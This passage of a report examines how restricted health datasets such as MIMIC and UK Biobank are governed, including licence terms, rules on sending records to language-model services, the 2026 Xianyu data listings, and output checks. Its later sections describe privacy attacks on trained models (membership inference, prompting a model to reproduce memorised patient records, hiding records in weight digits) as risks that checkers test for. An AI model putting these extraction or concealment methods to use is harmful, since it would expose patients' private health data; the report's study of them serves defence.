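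The only sanction in either document is termination, which either side can choose at any time. Neither document gives MIT the right to inspect a user's computer or expressly requires a user whose laptop is stolen to tell PhysioNet. Data use agreements commonly require the recipient to delete the data when the agreement ends. PhysioNet's does not, though the user must still keep the promises made in it.

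MIT could presumably sue for breach of contract or complain to the user's employer, but only if it discovered the breach. Losing access would hurt an academic whose future papers depend on MIMIC, but would have little effect on someone who already has a copy and plans to misuse it. The patients did not sign the agreement and would probably struggle to enforce it. HIPAA does not cover de-identified records, so the patients' protection against a curious researcher rests largely on this contract.

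### Sending records to a language model

The promise not to share access with "anyone else" is harder to interpret now that the recipient can be a chatbot as well as a person. A researcher who pastes a discharge note into a chatbot sends it to a company's computers. The company may store it, let employees read it to look for misuse, or train its next model on it.

PhysioNet's *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023) told users that their data use agreement forbids them from using MIMIC in ChatGPT or sending it through the API (a connection through which one program uses another) of a company like OpenAI. The notice lists services that PhysioNet considers suitable, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI, Amazon Bedrock, Google's Gemini through Vertex AI, and Anthropic's Claude. On Azure, users must opt out of human review, because their agreement does not allow them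 to let Microsoft examine the records for signs of abuse. The notice is dated 18 April 2023, but Google did not launch Gemini until that December, so PhysioNet must have edited the list later.

By September 2025 PhysioNet had become more cautious. Its *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) repeats the ban on sharing with third parties and strongly recommends models that run on the researcher's own computers. Anyone who uses a cloud service must make sure it retains none of the data. It also advises checking that the company will not train on the data and that no employee will read it. It warns that a service advertising "zero data retention" may still keep traces through logging or caching, and that providers can change their policies without notice. Researchers who cannot fully verify a service's practices should not use it.

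The new notice endorses no platform and states that PhysioNet cannot verify what outside services do. That leaves researchers to check the services themselves, though they are less able to do this than MIT. A doctoral student can read a settings page and a contract, but she can't inspect Google's servers. Taken literally, the instruction not to use a service that she can't fully verify would rule out every cloud service.

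The notice also seems inconsistent. If sending a note through an API counts as sharing it with a third party, the agreement forbids it however quickly the company deletes the note. PhysioNet seems to regard a service that keeps no data and shows none to its staff as a tool, like a rented computer, rather than a third party. That distinction is sensible, but it is not in the agreement.

*Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026) tested 13 language models under these rules, using questions about radiology reports from MIMIC-III. Every author had credentialed access, and the team sent report text to outside companies only under PhysioNet's policy. The paper cites both notices and mentions that the earlier one names Amazon Bedrock and Google Vertex AI, so researchers still use the old list as a guide although the new notice recommends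 no particular platform. The team published its code without any report text. The code fetches its worked examples from the restricted dataset each time it runs, so only someone with PhysioNet access can repeat the experiment.

Other teams describe their precautions differently. For *EHRNote-ChatQA*, Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write test questions from the complete discharge summaries of 1,000 MIMIC-IV patients, and they refer to HIPAA-compliant API access. A HIPAA-compliant vendor may still store records, so compliance does not guarantee zero retention, though one service can meet both requirements. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026), which also works with MIMIC-IV, reports using OpenAI's and Google's models in line with those companies' terms of service. Those terms are between the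 researcher and the company, and following them does not by itself satisfy PhysioNet's requirements.

A team that keeps patient records on its own machines may have to use a less accurate model. Kim and colleagues had 24 models answer series of linked questions about each patient and cite where in the notes each answer came from. Google's Gemini 3 Flash got every answer and every source right for 52% of patients. The best model in the study with downloadable weights, which a team can run on its own machines, did so for 17%. The gap was small on single answers without the sources, at 98% against 96%. Larger downloadable models would probably do better, but they need hardware that many university departments don't have.

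### How the National Institutes of Health controls access

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has a stricter procedure for human genetic data. *Human Genomic Data* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that NIH maintained or supported 28 collections of such data and restricted access to 21 of them.

A researcher applies for restricted data for a single project. An official authorised to sign for the university must also sign the application, which makes the university answerable for what the researcher does. A Data Access Committee then considers whether the project fits the limits on the data. If the participants agreed only to cancer research, for example, it will refuse a study of intelligence. It also considers whether the work could lead to discrimination against a group. Approval lasts a year, after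 which the researcher must apply again and report on progress.

PhysioNet approves a person, who can then use MIMIC for any scientific research, whereas NIH approves each project. If the Nairobi student switches from studying sepsis to predicting which patients will sue their doctors, she needs no new approval from PhysioNet as long as the work is research, but an NIH committee would have to review the new project first.

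NIH's security rules are also more specific. Users must report a breach to NIH within 24 hours of discovering it and meet minimum requirements such as strong authentication and encryption. In September 2025, NIH (2025) added common standards for security, applications and public reporting at its controlled-access repositories, with the last taking effect on 25 February 2026. These standards apply only where federal employees review requests and authorise access. PhysioNet receives NIH money, but its reviewers work at MIT, so the standards don't appear to cover it.

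In December 2025, NIH proposed requiring controlled access for many kinds of human data from research it supports, including personal health data, genomic data, individual records from clinical trials, and images of the face or head (NIH, 2025). Researchers could share such data openly only if participants had explicitly consented to open sharing and the institution judged the risk very low, or if federal law or an international agreement required or authorised it. A repository outside NIH's own system would have to review each request before granting access, authenticate the requester, restrict sharing with certain countries, and follow a recognised security standard, such as the federal government's NIST SP 800-171.

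PhysioNet's credentialed level would already meet some of these conditions, because staff review applicants, check their identities and block some countries. But users promise "reasonable and prudent care", which is much vaguer than a security standard with a list of controls, so PhysioNet might have to require more of its users or its own systems. The restricted level, where people sign an agreement but nobody vets them, would probably not meet the conditions. The policy would not force repositories to put new controls on data they had already shared, although somebody would have to assess the risk. Existing MIMIC releases would therefore not need new controls, and any effect would be on future releases.

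Comments on the proposal closed on 18 March 2026, and NIH has published them in *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026). It has not yet issued a final policy. In its response, FASEB, a federation of American biology societies, asked NIH to define the role of institutions in managing the data (Randolph, 2026, *FASEB Responds to Proposed NIH Controlled-Access Data Policy*). This matters to universities because they would have to protect the listed types of data even when they don't share them through a repository.

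### Whether researchers keep their promises

The best public figures on compliance are for NIH's genetic data. NIH told GAO that it had confirmed 40 violations between July 2018 and May 2024. All but four of them involved restricted data.

| Violation | Number |
|---|---|
| Publication did not cite the NIH database | 10 |
| Research outside the approved request | 7 |
| Security breach, such as a compromised server | 7 |
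| Research outside the limits on secondary use, such as for-profit research | 3 |
| Unapproved people used the data | 3 |
| Data still contained identifiers | 3 |
| Other | 7 |

NIH received about 47,200 access requests in the 2023 financial year and approved roughly 78% of them. If other years were similar, the forty violations it confirmed amount to about one for every 5,000 approvals.

The recorded rate of violations could be low because researchers almost always behave well, or because NIH seldom finds out when they don't. NIH learned of these cases from annual reports, researchers who reported themselves and whistleblowers. It did not proactively audit whether users encrypted the data or locked up their servers. The mix of violations supports the second explanation. The most common type, a missing citation, is about the easiest to spot because anyone can check the published paper. Nobody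 recorded a case of someone quietly trying to identify a participant, but one would expect no record even if it had happened. The true rate is probably well above one in 5,000, but how far above can't be determined from these figures.

NIH's committees also rarely imposed penalties. They did so in eight cases, for example by suspending access or requiring a plan to fix the problem, and nine cases were still under investigation in September 2024. Researchers who reported their own mistakes and fixed them quickly often faced no penalty. This leniency makes sense because NIH depends on researchers to report their mistakes, and harsher treatment would discourage them from doing so.

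GAO recommended that NIH monitor compliance proactively. NIH officials replied that comprehensive reviews would be difficult with so much research to oversee. The December 2025 proposal cites GAO's recommendation, but its minimum conditions for outside repositories cover who gets access and how the data are secured, and don't require anyone to check what users do afterwards.

All of Us, the federal volunteer programme, monitors its users. Researchers have to analyse the data on the programme's own cloud platform, staff carry out random audits, and the system raises an alert if someone moves a large amount of data. But the programme's ban on downloading detailed records of individuals still depended on users' honesty. Digital Health Insights reports that federal inspectors were able to start such a download by ticking a box to confirm that they understood the policy. The programme's data centre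 admitted that its software could not distinguish harmless results from sensitive records. NIH responded that it has other controls to compensate.

PhysioNet has no comparable public tally of violations. In October 2026 it began listing the publications that cite each dataset, which could help staff notice a project that strays from scientific research. But PhysioNet presents the lists as a way to discover papers, and warns that they may miss work that uses a dataset without citing it. Each year 15,000 publications cite its datasets, too many for anyone to read. MIT Jameel Clinic writes that the PhysioNet team hopes to set up a stronger oversight process.

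Some researchers clearly take the agreement seriously. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), which tests AI assistants on MIMIC-IV cases, treats its case files as bound by MIMIC's licence and gives them only to people with an active agreement. It publishes its code and the tested models' answers openly, on the grounds that these contain no patient-level data. The radiology study was more careful with answers and withheld any that quoted a report. Both teams may be right about their own files, but an assistant that answers questions about a patient can easily repeat a line from the patient's notes, and each team has to decide for itself what is safe to release. Teams that publish their precautions are also unlikely to be typical of everyone with a copy of MIMIC.

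### Delay and unequal access

Checking applicants takes staff, and PhysioNet has often had too few. It normally approves applications in one to two weeks, compared with the three to six months that a European access body may take to process a permit application. But in December 2020 PhysioNet (2020) stopped accepting new applications for more than two weeks to clear a backlog. In April 2022 PhysioNet (2022) warned of waits of up to 45 days. Staff were then reviewing about 350 applications a week, so a wait that long implies a queue of more than 2,000 people. In June 2026 PhysioNet's *Latest News* (2026) announced that staffing changes were likely to cause significant delays.

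A reviewer who handles applications at this rate can confirm an email address and a training record, but can hardly investigate motives. More thorough vetting would mean longer waits unless somebody paid for more reviewers. Delays also lead to lost research. Ziad Obermeyer, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, whom Merchant interviewed, argues that when data are slow and expensive to get, researchers first give up the risky ideas that could have transformed a field.

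PhysioNet is unusually generous to researchers in poorer countries, since MIMIC and the course are both free. People from more than 180 countries have registered, but this doesn't show how many get access to the data, because anyone can open an account. There seem to be no published figures on how many applicants from each country PhysioNet approves or how long they wait. The checks favour people at well-organised universities, which give their staff email addresses and list them in a directory. A hospital doctor who uses a personal email account and whose employer has no staff page needs a reference who answers promptly.

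Computing is a bigger obstacle. PhysioNet limits the speed of individual downloads. Some large datasets are free through Amazon's cloud, but Google charges for downloads from its cloud and for queries on its servers. Following the advice to run language models locally also requires suitable machines. A rich university can use hardware it already owns, while a poor one may have to choose between a weak model and a cloud service it can't verify.

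Since 2025 PhysioNet has blocked certain datasets for people in China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and in Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, to comply with a Justice Department rule on bulk transfers of Americans' sensitive data. The block also applies to researchers elsewhere with affiliations in those countries. NIH told its committees in April 2024 to reject new requests from the same countries, and a year later it barred institutions there from its controlled-access data altogether.

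None of the 40 violations that NIH had confirmed involved these countries, so they do not explain the ban. Researchers there had sent about 3,300 of the requests made in 2023, nearly all from China, and NIH had approved them at about the same rate as other requests. The main argument for the ban is that these governments could obtain the data and misuse it. American intelligence officials have warned that China collects genetic data on Americans and could use it for surveillance or coercion, and a researcher in China may be unable to refuse a demand from the state. NIH also said that a few requests had raised doubts about who was really making them, and that it lacked the resources to examine so many applications closely. NIH can see little of what users do, so the absence of confirmed violations offers little reassurance about a government that would conceal its misuse. But the ban also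 excludes the many Chinese intensive-care researchers who do not intend to misuse the data, and PhysioNet said explicitly that it was not judging their work.

### From MIMIC-IV to a product

Suppose four engineers at a start-up train a program on MIMIC-IV to warn nurses when a patient's kidneys are about to fail, and the company wants to sell it to hospitals. Each engineer needs their own access, because the licence is granted to individuals, not companies. A new colleague can't open the files until PhysioNet has approved that person too. If another firm buys the start-up, it does not acquire the right to use the data.

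The clause that matters most to the company limits the data to "lawful use in scientific research and no other" purpose. The licence neither defines scientific research nor bans companies or commercial use, and PhysioNet's users include staff of large technology companies. PhysioNet can exclude commercial use explicitly when contributors want this. It offers a non-commercial licence for open data, and it describes a dataset of children's voices as available for non-commercial research only. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* nonetheless describes its use of all its datasets, including MIMIC-IV, as non-commercial, so at least one team has kept to a narrower use than the licence explicitly requires.

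The words "and no other" favour the narrower reading. If the engineers train the program, measure its accuracy and publish the results, most people would call that research, even if a company pays their salaries. Going back to MIMIC-IV a year later to adjust the alerts for a customer would look much more like product development. Selling the program falls between these cases. The sale is a use of the data only if the program still counts as the data in some form. The licence does not mention trained models, although NIH has a rule about model parameters for its own restricted data.

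PhysioNet requires anything made from MIMIC and published on its site to stay under MIMIC's agreement. If the same rule applied to a program on sale, every nurse who used it would need credentialed access and could use it only for research, not to treat anyone, so the company could not sell it for patient care. The rule appears in PhysioNet's instructions for people who submit work to the site, so it may not apply to programs that companies distribute themselves.

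AlgoDx's sepsis program shows that a product trained on MIMIC can reach the market, but it does not show what the licence allows. AlgoDx used an earlier version of the database and may have had separate permission, and the regulators who cleared the program had no reason to enforce MIT's contract. The start-up should get MIT's answer in writing before it spends money on development.

The code-sharing clause applies only if the engineers publish their results. They must then contribute the associated code to a repository that is open to other researchers. The clause does not mention the trained model, so they could keep that private, but competitors would still see how they prepared the data. A company that wants to protect its methods therefore has a reason not to publish, which would leave doctors with less information when deciding whether to trust the program.

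The licence does not require the engineers to test the program on patients, so they could comply with it fully without measuring how often the program misses a failing kidney, in Boston or anywhere else. PhysioNet requires more of people who want to give a model away on its site, most of whom must first publish a peer-reviewed paper with rigorous validation and a comparison against other methods. The data come "as is", with no warranty of fitness for any particular purpose. The licence disclaims any liability on MIT's part if the program fails a patient in a hospital that bought it, and it gives the patient no claim against the company.

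## Secure research environments and output checks

Once a researcher has downloaded MIMIC, MIT cannot monitor the copy or take it back. A secure research environment instead keeps the records on a computing platform that the data holder controls, and approved researchers log in to analyse them there. British health bodies also call such a platform a trusted research environment or a secure data environment. Someone inspects any files that researchers want to take out, which is called an output check. The holding area where files wait for this check is often called an airlock.

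### The Five Safes

British operators of these platforms generally organise their safeguards around the Five Safes, which the Office for National Statistics first published in 2003 as a framework with four parts. The last column below shows how UK Biobank, a study of 500,000 British volunteers, applied the framework when it first shared data in 2012. The information in that column comes from the report of the study's Oversight Committee, UK Biobank (2026).

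| Part | Question | UK Biobank's original answer |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this a proper use of the data? | Only approved health research in the public interest |
| Safe people | Will these researchers follow the rules? | Vetting of every researcher |
| Safe settings | Does the place where they work prevent misuse? | A contract with strict security requirements |
| Safe data | How easily could someone recognise a person in the records? | De-identification |
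| Safe outputs | Could the results reveal anything about a person? | Review of researchers' publications |

The answers on settings and outputs are weak. Researchers worked on their own computers, so the safety of the setting depended on their keeping a promise, and a review of publications can't catch a file that nobody publishes. The Five Safes framework has no pass mark, so an organisation can answer all five questions without stopping anyone from taking the data. In *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026), the campaign group medConfidential complained that UK Biobank claimed to run a trusted research environment "seemingly without output checking", and that nobody independent had assessed it against the Five Safes. The group wrote this in March 2026, a month before the study's data was found for sale.

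### From login to release

Genomics England, a government-owned company, holds the genomes of NHS patients. Researchers who want to study them take a course in handling confidential data and get their own login to a secure research environment. Genomics England's *Importing and exporting files using the Airlock* compares the environment to "a reading library rather than a lending library". Researchers can search the records, run programs and save files, but all of their analysis happens inside the environment. Any software or data they bring in must pass through the Airlock, the system for importing and exporting files.

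When a researcher has finished a table, she submits a request to export it. Staff check that her project has been on the register for at least a month and that the request fits the project's scope, according to Genomics England's *airlock enabling ethical and secure data access in clinical genomics research*. They then search the file for identifiers and other risky content, and refer complex cases for further review. If they approve the file, she downloads it from a website outside the secure environment. Human reviewers also check exports at Our Future Health, a large British study of volunteers, and compare the findings with the aims of the researcher's study, according to *The 5 principles that keep our volunteers’ data safe*.

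Users can also take data out of a research environment without going through the airlock. Genomics England's *data security* forbids users to take screenshots or share their logins, and says that a deliberate breach by one user can lead to a ban on the whole institution. These rules rely on users to comply, since no software can stop someone from photographing a screen with a phone. One picture could capture a famous patient's record, but copying a list of 500,000 people at 40 lines a screen would take 12,500 pictures.

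### What a checker looks for in a table

Imagine that the Leeds researcher's table shows how many patients reacted badly to a drug.

| Age | Patients | Bad reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 40–49 | 212 | 14 |
| 50–59 | 340 | 31 |
| 60–69 | 298 | 2 |
| Total | 850 | 47 |

If a table shows that 47 patients had a reaction, with 14, 31 and 2 in three age groups, a checker would flag the 2. Each of those two patients could work out that only one other person in their age group had the reaction, and a colleague who knew of one case would learn that there was only one other. Deleting the 2 isn't enough, because anyone can subtract 14 and 31 from 47. UK Biobank therefore tells researchers who suppress a small number to leave it out of the total as well, which makes the total 45. They can also round every count to a multiple of at least five and calculate the total from the rounded counts, or merge age groups.

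Other privacy risks are harder to see. The highest age in a summary is one person's age, and a scatter plot may show a dot for every patient. If a table shows that all 12 patients from one village had the reaction, it reveals that each of them had it, even though 12 is not a very small number. Two tables that are safe separately can also reveal information about a patient when compared. If a researcher exports the same table again after one patient has withdrawn from the study, the difference between the two versions describes that patient. A checker needs a record of earlier exports to notice this.

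A checker should also open each file to catch data theft, such as a file labelled "results" that has one row per patient. This takes no statistical skill.

### Why model weights are harder to check

If the researcher trains a neural network, the file she wants to export contains its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, of which there may be millions. A checker who opens the file sees values such as 0.0173 and −0.442, none of which belongs to a particular patient or is a count of patients. Yet the network may have memorised details of individual records, spread across many weights.

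Some simpler models are easier to check. A decision tree sorts patients by a series of questions, and an end point that only one patient reached resembles a table cell with a count of 1. A nearest-neighbour model compares each new patient with stored records of earlier patients, so exporting the model also exports those records. A checker can refuse to release it based on the model type alone.

For a neural network, the checker has to test how the model behaves. One test is membership inference, in which the checker tries to work out whose records were in the training data. The checker runs 1,000 training records and 1,000 similar records from other patients through the model. Models often make smaller errors on records they trained on, so the checker guesses "training record" whenever the error falls below some cut-off. If the guesses are right about half the time, the test has revealed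 almost nothing about who was in the data. If they are right 70% of the time, it has revealed a good deal. This matters most when membership is itself sensitive, for instance when every training record came from an HIV clinic.

An attack's average accuracy can be close to chance even when some patients are at high risk. If an attack identified ten patients with certainty and guessed at random on the other 1,990 records, it would be right only 50.25% of the time. A careful checker therefore also looks at the records with the attack's most confident predictions.

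Another test is to plant invented records in the training data. After training, the checker gives the model the beginning of each one and sees whether it can supply the rest. If the model reproduces an invented patient's history, it could probably reproduce a real patient's too.

Developers can also limit memorisation during training through differential privacy. They cap the influence of each person's records on every adjustment of the weights, and add random noise. Let M be the training procedure, D and D′ two datasets that differ only in one person's records, and S any set of models that training might produce. The procedure is differentially private if, for every such choice,

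P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Here δ is a very small allowance for failure, and ε measures how much one person's data can affect the results. With ε at 0.1, adding or removing a patient makes no result more than about 11% more likely, apart from δ. With ε at 8, a result could become nearly 3,000 times as likely, so the guarantee alone gives little protection. Adding more noise lowers ε but makes the model less accurate, and accuracy tends to fall most for people with rare conditions. A checker can't tell from the weights alone whether a developer added the noise, so the environment's staff would have to supervise the training or provide the software for it.

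The tests above could miss deliberate theft. A dishonest researcher could hide patients' records in the last digits of the model's weights, where small changes barely affect the predictions. Staff could guard against this by rerunning the training from the researcher's code and exporting the resulting model instead of the researcher's copy, but that could double the computing bill.

The operator can avoid the problem by never releasing the weights, as NHS England planned with Foresight. The operator can then log and limit the questions that outsiders send to the model. This suits a research project better than a product for intensive care, because every hospital would have to send its patients' data to the environment and rely on getting an answer in time.

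UK Biobank has not decided how to treat model weights. Its Oversight Committee sees "a reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt a trained model to reproduce participants' data, and wants a faster review of this danger. The committee did not propose a test that a model must pass before leaving the platform.

### Twelve years of downloads at UK Biobank

UK Biobank recruited its participants between 2006 and 2010. They gave samples, answered questions about their lives, and agreed that academic and commercial researchers anywhere could use their data for health research in the public interest. From 2012, UK Biobank sent approved researchers copies of the de-identified data. The researchers' institutions signed a data use agreement, which UK Biobank calls a Material Transfer Agreement, and promised to delete the data when the project ended, normally after three years.

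UK Biobank built its secure environment, the Research Analysis Platform, mainly because the genome sequences of 500,000 people were too large to send out. All approved researchers could use the platform from September 2021, but they could still download most data other than the sequences. In mid-2024 UK Biobank made the platform the default and, with few exceptions, ended downloads of participants' records. By then more than 4,000 projects had received copies, and about 3,000 of them were still running and could keep their copies.

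Researchers could get around the new block on downloads. UK Biobank marked the files it supplied as non-downloadable, but researchers could still download files they had made themselves, because they needed to take out their results. A user could copy columns from a blocked file into a new one and download that. The rules forbade this, and the company that ran the platform looked for suspicious activity afterwards, but nobody inspected files before users downloaded them.

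In 2025 UK Biobank, NHS England and the government agreed to keep GP records off the platform until it had output checks. Other health records, including coded diagnoses, stayed available without these checks.

### Data on code-sharing sites, and the Guardian's test

Some of the downloaded data became public because journals often require researchers to publish their analysis code, and some researchers accidentally uploaded participants' records with it. UK Biobank first found such data on a code-sharing site in 2022, according to a letter to participants from its chief executive, Rory Collins (2026). The Oversight Committee says GitHub was by far the largest site involved. Collins attributes the exposures to "a small proportion" of researchers without giving a number, but even 1% of the more than 20,000 approved scientists would be more than 200 people.

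UK Biobank responded with compulsory training, a tool for checking code before publication, and daily automated searches. It also suspended a major American university because a researcher there was careless with the data. Such measures can shorten an exposure but can't recover copies strangers have already made. Keeping the data on the platform is a better remedy because it leaves researchers no local file to upload by mistake.

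In March 2026 the Guardian tested whether someone could recognise a person in data of this kind. According to Collins, a participant gave the newspaper specific health information, and journalists matched it with UK Biobank data to establish that she was in the study. Collins told participants that this was not a failure of confidentiality, because she had supplied the details herself, and that there was no evidence of anyone being "unwillingly identified". The Oversight Committee later took the same position and put the known rate of unwilling identification at less than one in 500,000 over 14 years.

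The Guardian got the facts with the participant's cooperation, but a former husband or a colleague might know the same facts without her help and could use them to make the same match. The committee's rate, like the lack of reported harm from MIMIC-III, reflects only cases that came to light. The committee acknowledged "a lack of hard evidence" on the risk when it called for outside research.

### The listings of April 2026

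On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank to warn that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff looked through more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered either help with analysis or summary statistics that anyone could download free, but three seemed to offer participants' records.

The first listing advertised tables of data, including coded diagnoses, on all 500,000 participants. UK Biobank's staff posed as buyers and received screenshots, which they traced to a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. The lead researcher there said that a postgraduate who was not registered on the project had used a colleague's login to export the data. Staff traced another listing to Tongji Hospital, where the lead researcher said that a temporary employee had got in through a registered researcher's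 account.

The remaining case is still unexplained. A screenshot in the listing showed participant codes that UK Biobank had supplied to a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, which was working with the China-Japan Union Hospital. But when the Beijing researchers obtained a dataset from the seller, it matched the data of a different project, at a hospital in Shanghai. The committee reports that UK Biobank believes all three datasets came from the platform, but warns that the account relies heavily on what the institutions said, with little chance to verify it.

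UK Biobank had vetted the registered researchers, but not the two people who used their accounts. Vetting can't prevent account sharing, and a second login step doesn't help much if a colleague willingly passes on the code. An output check could have stopped the files from being exported, regardless of who was logged in.

Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data. But Xianyu does not deliver files itself, and some sellers mentioned an online storage service, so a lack of recorded sales doesn't rule out transfers elsewhere. A contractor working for UK Biobank obtained a set of participants' records linked to the Tongji listing, so at least one seller did hand over data. In its *reply to smc exchange* (2026), medConfidential went further and wrote of the study's detailed health data that "It has all leaked". The evidence doesn't establish that. A seller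 advertised records of every participant, but the screenshots that UK Biobank checked contained only a subset. The group has a better case when it complains that the committee's report leaves participants unable to tell how much of their data is in circulation.

At the government's request, UK Biobank closed the platform on 23 April, ended all running analyses and banned the hospitals named in the three cases. It then wrote to about 425,000 participants. By 22 May, 158 had confirmed that they were withdrawing, about one in 2,700 of those contacted. Many were angriest that they had heard the news first from the media.

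### The nine recommendations

The Oversight Committee reported to the board on 1 June 2026, and the board accepted all nine of its recommendations.

1. Tell a standing committee of the board about an incident within 24 hours.
2. Obtain contact details for every participant, and be able to write to all of them on the same day.
3. Commission an outside review of the security of UK Biobank's systems.
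4. Review how researchers get access, how UK Biobank monitors them and whether it should punish breaches more severely.
5. Create a security team that actively looks for misuse and for exposed data.
6. Remove downloaded copies from researchers' computers as far as possible, and audit the deletions according to risk.
7. Prevent further downloads of participants' records, first with manual output checks and later with automated ones.
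8. Commission research with other data holders into the risk of re-identification, including the risk from new AI models.
9. Reconsider how much risk of data loss the board is willing to accept.

The seventh would close the route that the sellers apparently used. The sixth deals with a larger and older problem. About 1,500 institutions were allowed to download data before the change in 2024, and about 700 have failed to confirm that they deleted their copies. About 200 have exemptions that let them keep copies. UK Biobank's contract allows audits, unlike PhysioNet's agreement for MIMIC. An auditor can inspect a university's server but is unlikely to find a copy on a memory stick, so some of this data probably cannot be recovered.

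The fifth addresses a failure of detection. An independent risk expert hired by the committee found that UK Biobank's monitoring had picked up none of the listings, and that without the tip-off UK Biobank might never have known about them. The committee was less independent, because its members already sat on UK Biobank committees and its secretary was the study's general counsel, who had helped to manage the response. The committee still criticised UK Biobank for policing researchers too slowly and for taking too long to inform the board and the participants.

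### Reopening in stages

UK Biobank first planned a lighter remedy. In April, Collins told participants that the platform would return with a strict limit on the size of exported files and daily monitoring of exports. A size limit would stop someone from taking whole genomes, but not from taking a useful table. Ten one-character codes for each of 500,000 people take up about five megabytes. A small neural network with a million weights is roughly the same size, so a limit low enough to block the table would also block the network.

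The later plan relies on output checks. Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, told researchers that access would return in phases from September. At first they would be able to analyse data but not download results. A manual check with limited capacity would follow later in the year, and an automated one by early 2027. The automated check may arrive later than that, because under the Oversight Committee's detailed timetable the AI software that will judge the files will only be ready between April and June 2027.

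UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* sets three conditions for access. Outside experts must confirm that the platform is secure, the public bodies that supply health records must approve, and each project and institution must be up to date with training, annual reports and deletions. The last condition gives the 700 institutions that never confirmed deletion a strong reason to do so.

In mid-September researchers were still asking when they could use the UK Biobank platform again. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reports that Collins announced on 22 October that a security company had cleared the platform, but that the government and the bodies controlling the health data had yet to give their approval. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invites the university's users to a session on 16 December about the "staged reopening" and what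 they will be able to export from the platform.

The Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), published on 2 July, is guidance for government-funded holders of human genomic data on how to decide who gets access, how researchers should reach the data, and what to consider when an application comes from abroad. Progress Educational Trust's *uk biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026) notes that the guidance focuses on the Five Safes. UK Biobank already applied that framework when its data went on sale, so the effect of the guidance will depend on whether anyone checks organisations' answers to the framework's questions. The guidance also concerns genomic data, while the listings that UK Biobank traced mostly involved tables of health information. Whole genome sequences were the only part of the collection that researchers had never been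 able to download.

### What the checks cost

The closure locked out researchers around the world, and UK Biobank emailed 28,582 of them that day. Some lost half-finished analyses, and others wrote in about thesis deadlines and funded projects. UK Biobank has extended every project by six months, but by October the platform had been shut for about that long and Collins was still waiting for approval.

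UK Biobank has also stopped accepting new applications and hopes to resume in late 2026. Researchers whose applications were under review in April must apply again, according to UK Biobank's *My application was under review when the UKB-RAP closed* (2026). UK Biobank's *When will there be any new data releases?* (2026) puts the next data release in the first half of 2027.

Permanent manual checking would also be expensive. UK Biobank estimates that it would need more than 80 full-time staff, which would cost over £4 million a year at an assumed £50,000 each. It therefore wants software to do most of the checking. But stolen data will be very rare, so even accurate software may stop many more legitimate files than stolen ones. Suppose researchers ask to export 100,000 files a year, ten of which contain participants' records, and the software catches nine of the ten but wrongly stops 1% of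 the rest. Staff would have to review about 1,000 legitimate files to find the nine stolen ones. That is manageable, and far less work than reading all 100,000, but one stolen file would still get through.

Eighty salaries seem a small expense compared with half a year in which nobody could use the platform, though they must have looked like a lot of money before anything went wrong. Even a slow manual check from 2024 onwards would probably have held up research less than the closure did. The delay may also harm patients elsewhere. A team that had finished training a model on the platform in April could not take it to a hospital for testing, and still won't be able to in the first phase of the reopening, because no results may leave the platform.

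## Rules for models trained on restricted records

Anyone who obtains a copy of a trained model can query it as often as they like without the hospital that supplied the records knowing. The risk to patients depends on how much the model has retained about them. Some data holders require researchers to delete their models at the end of a project, while other models are online for anyone to download.

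### Memorisation and sound inference

A model that has memorised a patient's record may reveal details of it to anyone who asks the right questions. Membership inference, a narrower attack that output checkers can use as a test, shows only whether the record was in the training data. For MIMIC, a successful attack would show that the person was once a patient at a Boston hospital.

A model that has memorised a patient's record can appear to be making a sound diagnosis. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, give the example of a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough, for whom a useful model should suggest tuberculosis. If the model is told only about high blood pressure and knee pain, but suggests tuberculosis because the patient's training data included it, it has exposed a private fact.

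In principle, a developer could check whether a prediction comes from a patient's own record by training the model twice, with and without that record. Suppose the model trained with the record gives a 40% chance of tuberculosis. If the model trained without it gives 39%, the prediction comes from other patients' records, but if it gives 2%, the prediction comes from the patient's own. Nobody does this for every patient, because it would mean training the model hundreds of thousands of times. Researchers instead use tests that need less computation but give less certain answers.

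Preventing a model from memorising records does not prevent the harm that accurate inferences can cause. An employer who obtained part of someone's record could use a good model to guess the rest, whether or not that person was in the training data.

### Six tests on a model trained on MIMIC-IV

EHRMamba2 takes a sequence of codes from a medical record, covering diagnoses, drugs, laboratory results and the time between them, and generates the codes likely to come next. Tonekaboni's team chose it partly because its training data, MIMIC-IV, are available to other researchers, which let the team compare its output with the real records. They assumed an attacker who can send the model prompts but can't inspect its weights, and whose knowledge of a patient ranges from their age to the first 50 codes in their record.

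The first test measured how closely the model could reproduce what happened to a patient. The team had it generate 100 codes for each of about 3,000 people in the training data and calculated the distance from the true sequence. Two drugs for the same illness counted as close, and events at the wrong time added to the distance. Longer prompts gave closer matches. But the closest matches were short sequences of routine, mostly normal laboratory results, and an attacker would learn very little from knowing that a patient's sodium was normal.

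The second test therefore looked only at diagnoses that carry a stigma. The team removed from the prompt any code directly related to the diagnosis, then generated many possible continuations. They counted a positive prediction if the diagnosis appeared in more than 30% of the continuations.

| Diagnosis | Patients who have it | AUROC from age alone | AUROC from 50 codes | Positive predictions that were right (50 codes) | Cases found (50 codes) |
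|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease, such as HIV | 4.7% | 0.55 | 0.74 | 41% | 1.8% |
| Substance abuse | 6.7% | 0.62 | 0.75 | 58% | 8.4% |
| Mental illness | 6.0% | 0.60 | 0.72 | 72% | 11.4% |

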